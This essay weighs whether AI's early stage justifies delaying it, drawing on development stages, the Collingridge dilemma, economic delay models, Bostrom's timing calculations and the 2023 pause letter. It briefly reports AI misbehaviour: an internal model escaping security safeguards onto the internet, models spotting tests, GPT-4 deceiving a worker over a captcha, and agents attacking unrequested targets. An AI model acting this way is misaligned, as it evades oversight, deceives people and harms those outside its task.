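# Is AI at an early stage, and does that justify delaying it?

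## What "early stage" means and what can be delayed

In the dispute over whether to delay artificial intelligence (AI), the term mostly refers to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which write text and computer code, answer questions, make images and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build the strongest systems, known as frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Calls to slow or stop the work go back years. People on every side say that AI is at an early stage, but they disagree about what follows. Some think the technology is too immature to deploy, some think it is too weak to be worth delaying, and others want to create ways to slow or stop development before far stronger systems arrive.

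By the end of November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had put off training its next model until at least January, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked the whole industry to accept limits until researchers can better understand and monitor their models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Both companies sell AI, and Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so both have a financial interest in what they claim about how far along AI is.

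### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 independent experts wrote on the initiative of governments, divides AI development into six overlapping stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and sound, much of it from the internet. The second stage is pretraining, the long first phase of training. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They do not program the resulting abilities by hand. Pretraining produces a base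 model, which has wide knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

Post-training needs less computing power than the initial training but a lot of human labour. Developers train the base model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises those they don't. The reward may come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers alternate training and testing until the model meets the specification. They then add other software, such as a chat window, web access, filters that block dangerous requests, and code that lets the model plan and use tools.

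Deployment means putting the trained model to use, either externally for customers or internally for the developer's own work. Outsiders learn little about internal deployment.

Even if a company stops pretraining, it can probably keep releasing better products for some time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger pretraining runs, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. Once a model is released, other developers can also train smaller models on its answers (distillation), which gives them some of the new capability even if the original developer keeps the weights secret. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them.

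### Four meanings of "early"

AI is at an early stage as a science, in the sense that nobody can calculate what a frontier model will be able to do before it is built, as an engineer can calculate what a bridge will carry. Researchers still understand little of what goes on inside the models, and new abilities sometimes appear without warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence runs to December 2025, adds that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Testing has also become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

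How reliable a technology is and how well people understand it are separate questions. Doctors prescribed aspirin with good results for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and a well-understood machine can still break down every week. AI systems invent facts, write faulty code and go off course in long projects after a simple mistake. Existing techniques lower the failure rate, but not enough for many high-stakes settings.

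Another claim is that AI is far below the capability it will eventually reach. This is a forecast, though people often state it as an observation. The same experts consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI begins to speed up AI research. Someone who expects progress to level off should call today's models mature.

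Last, a technology can work well and still have barely spread. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by the end of 2025. In some countries over half the population used them, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. Reorganising a hospital around a chatbot is also a much bigger change than typing questions into one, and some scholars expect that slower kind of adoption to take decades.

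Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, is late on one of these scales and early on others. In October 2026 the company announced that the model had designed more efficient quantum circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer runs, for eight computational tasks. Some designs improved on published circuits by a factor of ten or more, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. By the company's own figures, the model is very advanced compared with the published work of human specialists. But an automated evaluator gave feedback on every attempt, so we can infer little from the result about how often the model errs without one. A better circuit also doesn't explain how the model arrived at it. The designs had been public for only weeks, hardly long enough to change how anyone builds quantum software.

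### When AI counts as transformative

People who say AI is far from its eventual level have some endpoint in mind, often transformative AI, which means AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The wording goes back to Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who wrote in 2016 of a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) lists his definition alongside three others, one of which covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. That definition is so broad that some systems in everyday use would already meet it.

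Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose three levels instead. AI is narrowly transformative if it could change one domain in a practically irreversible way, as nuclear weapons changed war. It is transformative if the change reaches most important parts of life, as electricity did. It is radically transformative, the sense Karnofsky uses, if the change matches the agricultural or industrial revolution. They thought that wider use of the AI available at the time, in surveillance for instance, could already be narrowly transformative.

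The definitions differ partly because some writers define AI by its effects and others by its abilities. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defines "powerful AI" by its abilities. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Testers could check much of that on the day the developer finishes the model, before it has changed anything. Nobody can confirm an effect such as an industrial revolution until it is well under way, and its timing also depends on how quickly firms and governments adopt the technology. So two people can agree on what AI will be able to do in 2028 and still disagree by decades about when it becomes transformative.

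### Three arguments from earliness

The case that AI is too immature to deploy rests on gaps in the science and failures in use. It also depends on two unstated assumptions, that systems mature in the laboratory and that they do harm only outside it. Both are doubtful. Developers find many faults only in real use, which is why monitoring after release counts as a stage of development. Systems can also cause trouble before release. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models because an internal model had got past security safeguards and onto the internet without authorisation, Business Standard reported. The argument is sound for a hospital ward or a power grid, where the failure rate alone can settle the matter, but it is weaker as a general case for keeping AI off the market.

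People who think AI too weak to be worth delaying start from the low level of capability. If present systems cannot do grave harm, a delay forgoes benefits and buys nothing. At the end of 2025 they could point to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where the experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of human control, although criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI in cyberattacks. The premise underneath is that there will be time to brake later: danger will show itself early, and whoever has to act will act quickly. (Economists discuss the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known as option value.)

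Amodei's change of position is a small test of that premise. In January 2026 he wanted limited rules, and wrote that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed then. By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of capability, partly because AI had been advancing drastically fast since about that summer. He heads an AI company, and his alarm is not a measurement. Still, if he is even roughly right, the warning came eight months later, and few legislatures could have written, passed and enforced a law in that time.

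The precursor argument is that today's models may be tolerable, but they lead to much stronger ones, and mechanisms for slowing AI take a long time to build. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Pachocki warned that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027. The argument assumes that present systems resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for mechanisms designed now to work on them later. If they don't, society may be stuck with rules that fail to address the danger. Amodei conceded in January that regulation often backfires, especially when the technology changes rapidly.

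The argument also suits a company that builds frontier models, since it condemns nothing now on sale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wants pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. Critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that favour itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law he proposes would bind only frontier companies, which weakens the second charge somewhat but does not remove it.

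### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that recurs in these arguments. When a technology is new, society can still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and the people who depend on it resist change.

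Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, which includes ways around the dilemma. He advised keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. He also argued that decisions should be corrigible, meaning that people can discover a mistake and undo it at bearable cost. Frontier AI does poorly by that standard, since developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and developers have announced plans to spend hundreds of billions on data centres.

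*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on some forty years of cases, suggests that technological risks have been managed better than the theory implies. Regulators coped with many new sources of pollution because the pollution did harm in familiar ways. Rare disasters in nuclear power and aviation were poorly understood, but a limited number of competent operators could build in many layers of precaution. In the early 1970s, biologists observed a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, the splicing of genes between organisms, while experts assessed the danger. The work then resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and the feared catastrophe never came. The article itself raises the question of whether the scientists were prudent or lucky, which the outcome can't settle.

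AI appears there by name among the hard cases, as a diffuse and poorly defined collection of technologies for which controls easily miss their target. That description fits AI's uses, but frontier training looks more like nuclear power because it needs vast installations that few organisations can afford. However, the biologists' moratorium drew on public funding and a small, close community of researchers, and competing private companies offer much less of either.

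Collingridge also expected people to understand a technology better as it spread. But hundreds of millions of people already use AI systems that their makers cannot explain, so policymakers face both halves of his dilemma at once, with a technology that is poorly understood and already hard to control.

### What a delay can stop, and who can impose one

"Delaying AI" can refer to very different acts, depending on where in the process the delay falls.

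| What stops | What can carry on | Case or proposal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| External release | Internal use and further training | Amodei's proposed law, under which regulators could block a release | Diario TI |
| Internal use | Training, and sales to customers | Anthropic's 14-day wait before a model that advances the frontier may help research on stronger ones | Business Standard |
| Post-training | Use of finished models, pretraining of the next | OpenAI's pause of September 2026, which covered training and evaluation more broadly | Business Standard |
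| Pretraining | Post-training and release of existing models | Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November to January | Business Standard |
| A whole line of research | Neighbouring research | The moratorium on recombinant DNA | *Social Control of Technological Risks* |

A delay earlier in the process stops more, but the people who impose it know less about what they are stopping. There is no model to test before pretraining. Testers can examine a model for months before its release, but by then the developer may have been using it internally, perhaps to build its successor. That possibility is the reason for the 14-day wait, which Anthropic presents as a first brake on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

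A single firm can delay its own work at any time without others' agreement, but its rivals can carry on. OpenAI said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, though this is the company's own account. If the whole industry delayed together, much of that disadvantage would disappear. Pachocki proposes a joint delay of this kind, with common thresholds that no developer crosses until safety research reaches a set milestone, but he did not name the first threshold or a date.

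A government can compel developers within its jurisdiction. Hashim and colleagues reported in November that California had unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories, and that Congress was considering an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. But no government can bind developers abroad, so Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

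Imposing a delay on unwilling parties requires a way to detect violations. At a DealBook panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training. The neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin reported in *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). That looks overstated for now, because a pretraining run on a hundred thousand chips is hard to hide, but it may look less so later. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distillation and methods that spread training over many sites have already made many AI projects less dependent on large central installations. Inspectors will find small, scattered projects much harder to count.

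## When waiting pays: the economic models

Even a delay that governments can enforce may be a bad idea. During the delay, patients go without medicines that AI might have helped to find, and firms go without better tools. Economists and philosophers have built models to work out when the knowledge gained by waiting outweighs these losses. Their conclusions range from adopting AI slowly and cautiously to moving almost as fast as possible, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of a danger and whose lives count.

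### Option value and a rule for delay

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the basic idea in a 1974 article, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, on whether to develop a natural area. Suppose a dam in a canyon is worth 100 if engineers build it now and 95 if they build it next year. Without a dam, the canyon has a 30% chance of being worth 200 and a 70% chance of being worth 20, and a year's study will show which. Waiting for the study is worth 126.5 on average, because the government can then keep the canyon if it is worth 200 and build the dam if it isn't. Building now is worth only 100, though that is still better than deciding now to keep the canyon for good, which is worth 74 on average.

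The extra 26.5 is the gain from keeping the choice open, minus the cost of waiting a year. It depends on both irreversibility and learning. If the government could cheaply remove the dam and restore the canyon, or if the study would teach it nothing, it would have no reason to wait.

A simple rule for AI follows the same logic. Let p₀ be the probability of serious harm if developers go ahead now, p₁ the probability if they wait, H the size of the harm, and B the benefits that people forgo by waiting. Delay pays if

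(p₀ − p₁) × H > B

Suppose a year's delay loses 1 unit of benefit and the harm would be 200 units. If a year of study cuts the risk from 5% to 4.9%, waiting avoids 0.2 units of expected harm, which is too little to justify the delay. If it cuts the risk to 3%, waiting avoids 4 units and is well worth it. Waiting a year breaks even when it cuts the risk by half a percentage point. A shorter delay needs a smaller reduction. At the same yearly rate of loss, waiting six weeks is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points.

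The starting risk is 5% in both cases, so we can't decide whether to delay AI from that risk alone. The stage of development matters because it affects how much people can learn during the delay. Researchers may learn little in a year if nobody yet knows what the dangerous system will look like, and a great deal if they have that system in the laboratory. The rule counts only study that makes a system safer, but study can also show that a system is too dangerous to release at all, just as waiting a year might save the canyon.

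### Adopting slowly while suspicion fades

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT, applies this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. In the model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. Society does not know whether the new technology can do great damage, and each year without a disaster makes people a little less suspicious that it can. If a disaster happens, only some sectors can switch back to the old technology.

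For each sector there is a largest potential damage, L, at which switching is still worthwhile. With one constant set to 1 for simplicity, the formula in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) becomes

L = 1 + (ρ − g_N) × [(1 − R)/(μλη) − R/(ρ − g_O)]

L is a multiple of the new technology's output in the sector. R is the old technology's productivity divided by the new one's, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the new and old technologies. Three terms describe the danger. μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the harm becomes apparent if it is, and η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back afterwards.

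Suppose, using invented numbers, that the new technology is 25% more productive (R = 0.8) and grows at 3% a year against 1% for the old, with ρ at 5%, λ at 10% and η at 50%. If people put the chance that the technology is harmful at 20%, L is 1, so only sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output should switch. If that estimate falls to 10%, L rises to 1.4 and more sectors should switch. The best path is therefore gradual, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is typically convex, meaning adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

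Faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly when the potential damage is large and proportional to the new technology's productivity. Faster growth then means greater damage, and a society that cannot switch back has to live with it. Raising the technology's growth rate from 3% to 4% therefore lowers L from 1.4 to 1.2.

The terms μ, λ and η appear only multiplied together, so halving η, the chance of getting stuck, has the same effect on L as halving the suspicion. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero and society should adopt the technology wherever it is more productive. The result therefore depends heavily on η, which surely differs between a spelling checker and an AI system that runs a power grid.

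In the model, private firms adopt too fast when they do not bear all the damage they cause. A single rule for every sector helps but generally does not fix this. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reported the tentative policy conclusion as slower deployment, with a tax on machine learning and limits on its use in some sectors. The model concerns the adoption of a technology that already exists, and low-risk sectors may start at once, so it does not justify stopping frontier training.

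### When people learn only by using AI

In the Acemoglu and Lensman formula, suspicion that the technology is harmful fades over time, however few sectors use it. Joshua Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers the case where people discover harms only through use. Delay then postpones both the benefits and the knowledge of harms. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption in schools and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to judge without real deployment.

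In the same invented example, society initially puts the chance that the technology is harmful at 20%, and full use of a harmful technology would reveal the harm at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years of full use without harm, the estimate falls to about 8%. If only a tenth of the economy uses the technology and people learn in proportion, the estimate is still about 18% after ten years. If nobody uses it, the estimate stays at 20%, so a regulator who is waiting for reassurance will never get it.

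Gans concludes that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. A school can stop using AI tutors after a bad year, but if an experiment ends in catastrophe, people learn of the danger too late to undo the harm. His argument is persuasive for harms that are visible and spread over many small cases, which include much of what regulators deal with, but it offers little help with a system that might escape control.

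Gans himself seems to favor a middle course between rushing and pausing. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he accepts that unintended consequences of AI are likely to be hard to reverse, but he prefers small-scale experiments to a pause, so that people can find the harm while they can still limit it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose something similar in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A regulator first decides whether developers may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a restricted setting, and then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. They doubt that a tax alone would be enough, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each one expects.

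### How much risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers a harm from which nobody recovers. AI makes society richer every year, but every year it also carries the same small risk of human extinction. A planner chooses T, the number of years to run it, so as to maximise the chance of survival times the welfare of the survivors:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

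Here δ is the yearly extinction risk, g is the growth that AI brings, c₀ is consumption today, and the function u turns consumption into welfare. The planner should stop once another year of growth would raise welfare by a smaller percentage than δ.

In an illustrative case, growth is 10% a year, the extinction risk is 1% a year, and people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Survivors would then be about 55 times richer, but the chance of extinction over that period is one in three. If people are more risk-averse, so that the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of income, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner should not switch the AI on under either assumption about welfare.

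The choice between these utility functions changes the acceptable risk about eightfold, and few people could say with confidence which one matches their own preferences. The more cautious function assumes that extra wealth adds little to welfare once a society is rich. In the example, even unlimited wealth raises the welfare of a year of life only from 6 to 7, so it justifies a one-off extinction risk of at most 14%.

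This restraint weakens if AI lengthens lives. Extra years of life are the same kind of good as the years put at risk, so they do not lose value as people grow richer. If AI also doubled remaining lifespan, the cautious planner in the example would accept a one-off risk of up to 57%. Jones likewise finds that the tolerable risk rises greatly once AI can reduce mortality.

In the basic model, AI does not become safer with time, so a pause before starting has no safety value. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Tom Houlden, 2024) adds the possibility that it does. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a programming error had affected his results on the best length of pause, because the code had settled on solutions that were only locally optimal. With the corrected code, the best pause is longer than zero in some cases.

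### Bostrom's case for haste

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for warning about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ordinary mortality, and about 170,000 people die each day.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence could hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x must be below 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

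Those numbers compare launching now with never launching. To find the best date, Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the continuous rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a table of results, from which these are taken:

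| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

This model applies the same decision rule but measures outcomes in lives. The optimal wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. That rate is an input to the model, and nobody has measured it. A later model, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), treats the productivity of safety work as uncertain.

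Impatience greatly changes some of the results. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, centuries of extra life lose most of their value. At a risk of 50% with no safety progress, the best choice changes from launching at once to never launching. With progress of 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. But if life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is again the best choice in both cases.

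Even in the cautious versions, launching still carries a lot of risk. With discounting, better lives and some risk aversion included, a society that starts with a 50% risk and reduces it by 10% a year should wait 8.4 years and then launch with a risk of about 21%.

### An early pause or a late one

Bostrom thinks a pause does the most good when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas, exists but is not yet widely used, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, then 25% for a year, then 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that.

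At those rates, the first 3.6 months remove 30% of the remaining risk. Before AGI, when progress is 5% a year, the same period removes 1.5%. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the risk today is 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives. If society can also choose the speed of development, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

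The preference for a late pause follows almost directly from the assumed rates. These rates have some support, since a finished system gives researchers something concrete to study. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which would make those first months less productive than he supposes. The plan also requires people to recognise the right moment to pause and be able to stop then. If a system could do serious harm inside the company that built it, that moment will have passed by the time testing begins.

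Launching on a fixed date is a crude plan, so Bostrom also models safety tests. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time, and society uses the results to decide whether to launch or keep working. In the five-year scenario, with the initial danger unknown, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they shorten the wait by two years and leave the risk slightly higher. In both scenarios, people are better off on average than with a date chosen in advance, provided decision-makers act on the results.

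Bostrom does not claim that his models justify any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse a later one that would have helped. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military. Computing power and methods may build up during the pause and allow a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends, and a short moratorium may become a permanent ban. Most of these risks are plausible, but he gives no probabilities for them, so the calculated delays do not account for them.

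### Whose lives count

The most common objection to Bostrom is that he counts only people who are alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that the calculation leaves out future generations and most of what living people want besides long and pleasant lives. He thinks the average person would find it crazy to be asked to weigh a thousand years of life against even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and sees "a shockingly elitist mindset" in Bostrom's silence on this.

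A critic in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, since they too faced certain death. If they had, the critic said, humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the narrow view all things considered, but that it is worth working out what one element of a complicated ethics implies. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, asked plainly, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. The survey is some evidence that the public does not judge extinction the way philosophers of the far future do, but it is hardly evidence that people would accept a 50% chance of dying next year.

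The best delay depends heavily on the death rate used in the formula. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months, because 2.5% of living people die in each year of waiting. Someone who cares only about the survival of humanity would replace the individual death rate with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1% before a successful launch and zero afterwards (invented figures), the best delay is 29 years. Bostrom notes that his earlier work, which gave weight to all possible future people, could justify very long delays if they lowered the risk of extinction.

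*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off danger of launching AGI against the background danger to humanity. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk. This fits the pattern that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young can wait.

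The 97% limit has another problem, even for people who care only about the living. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that his probability of extinction could also stand for the share of people who die at launch. Because the simplest model averages over life-years, it gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 97% of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the second option mass murder.

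One forum critic predicted that readers would remember little more than the surgery metaphor and a vague sense that speed is good. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced the paper in *Import AI 445* on 16 February 2026 with the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", but he added that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

### When rivals do not wait

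These models assume a planner who can make everyone wait, which a single company can't do. Suppose again that a year's study cuts the risk from 5% to 3%, for a gain of 4 and a loss of 1 from the delay. If there is an 80% chance that a rival launches an equally dangerous system in the meantime, the expected gain falls to 0.8. That is less than the loss, so the delay is no longer worthwhile.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can move faster by skimping on safety. The danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to one another, or when they know more about one another's progress.

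Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use some of its lead to take precautions. Such a pause needs no enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the lead at a few months, while the best pause in many of his scenarios is over a year. A pause longer than the lead would need government action or an agreement between rivals, and would be more likely to fail, drive work into secret programmes or never end. For two countries that are about equally advanced, he suggests the more modest step of suspending large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres are idle.

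Even that option requires preparation in advance. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should make radical efforts to keep their choices open if transformative AI is possible, because technology often moves faster than law. Governments can train inspectors and draft an agreement while giving up almost none of AI's benefits, so B in the decision rule is close to zero, and even a small chance of needing the pause can justify the preparation.

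## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

Most of this economic work appeared after the first big public call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published that March shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, under independent audit. Companies could keep selling and improving their existing models.

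The signatories believed AI had reached a stage where it was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and where nobody, including its creators, could understand, predict or reliably control it. Their evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans was OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper of early experiments by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. The alarm therefore rested partly on the findings of companies with a stake in the model. OpenAI had also written that developers might at some point need outside review before training new systems, and might have to limit the growth of computing power. The signatories replied that this point had arrived.

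Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later reached 31,810. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, and had advised on the text, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Pranksters added false names, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who opposed the pause. PC Gamer noted in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* that the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms, so his motives were open to question.

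No leading developer announced a pause. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 others also signed. The statement did not commit any of them to a delay.

### Too early, too distracting, too short

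LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, thought AI was too primitive for a pause to make sense. In an online discussion in April, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause* (2023), LeCun accepted that machines would equal or surpass people in every domain within a few decades. But he thought the models of that time had a very superficial understanding of reality. They had trained on more text than a person could read in 20,000 years, yet no machine could learn to drive in about 20 hours, as a teenager can. He considered work on the safety of human-level AI premature until somebody had a blueprint for it, since nobody can "design seatbelts for a car if the car doesn't exist". Ng added that a short stop at the start of a 50-year journey would hardly help.

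Russell had a good answer to this, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was already quoting in 2017. If astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once. The Future of Life Institute also pointed to dangers from systems that already existed. In 2022, researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead. GPT-4, when testers prompted it, had tricked a human worker into solving a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep machines out.

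Ng also thought it implausible, "for decades or maybe centuries", that an AI would escape and outsmart the billions of people who wanted to stop it. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and went after targets that, by Amodei's account, nobody had asked them to attack. This fell far short of outsmarting humanity. Ng added that if an AI did escape, governments could order companies to shut down their servers. That still works for a system that runs only on those servers, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and governments would have no single owner to order to shut it down.

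The two sides agreed on more than it seemed. Like the signatories, Ng wanted more safety research, auditing and public funding. LeCun accepted regulation of products, but both he and Ng objected to stopping research.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose paper on the dangers of language models the signatories had cited, made a different complaint. In a statement for Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they objected to the talk of "powerful digital minds", which they thought exaggerated what the products could do and drew attention away from the companies' conduct. They listed present harms, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of other people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for their products'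 output.

The Future of Life Institute replied that it cared about present harms too, and that people could work on both. It had supported the EU's AI Act, for example. This reply is fair in principle, but the critics look right about present harms. A pause on training larger models would have done almost nothing about the harms on DAIR's list, because these came from systems already in use. The same letter proposed measures that might have helped, such as liability and the labelling of synthetic media, but these got far less attention than the pause.

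Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, refused to sign for the opposite reason. He thought six months was better than nothing but far too short, because the real danger would come after AI had matched human intelligence. He wanted to shut down frontier training everywhere, and was willing to see governments destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The Future of Life Institute conceded that its list of reforms would take longer than six months, and hoped that the pause would channel political will towards them. Six months might also have served as a rehearsal, in which companies and inspectors found out whether they could verify a pause. But the companies might have had no big training run to pause. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that most participants in a debate about pausing, hosted by the Center for Effective Altruism in autumn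 2023, thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big run anyway. He added that the organisers could find nobody to defend a six-month pause.

### Compute overhang

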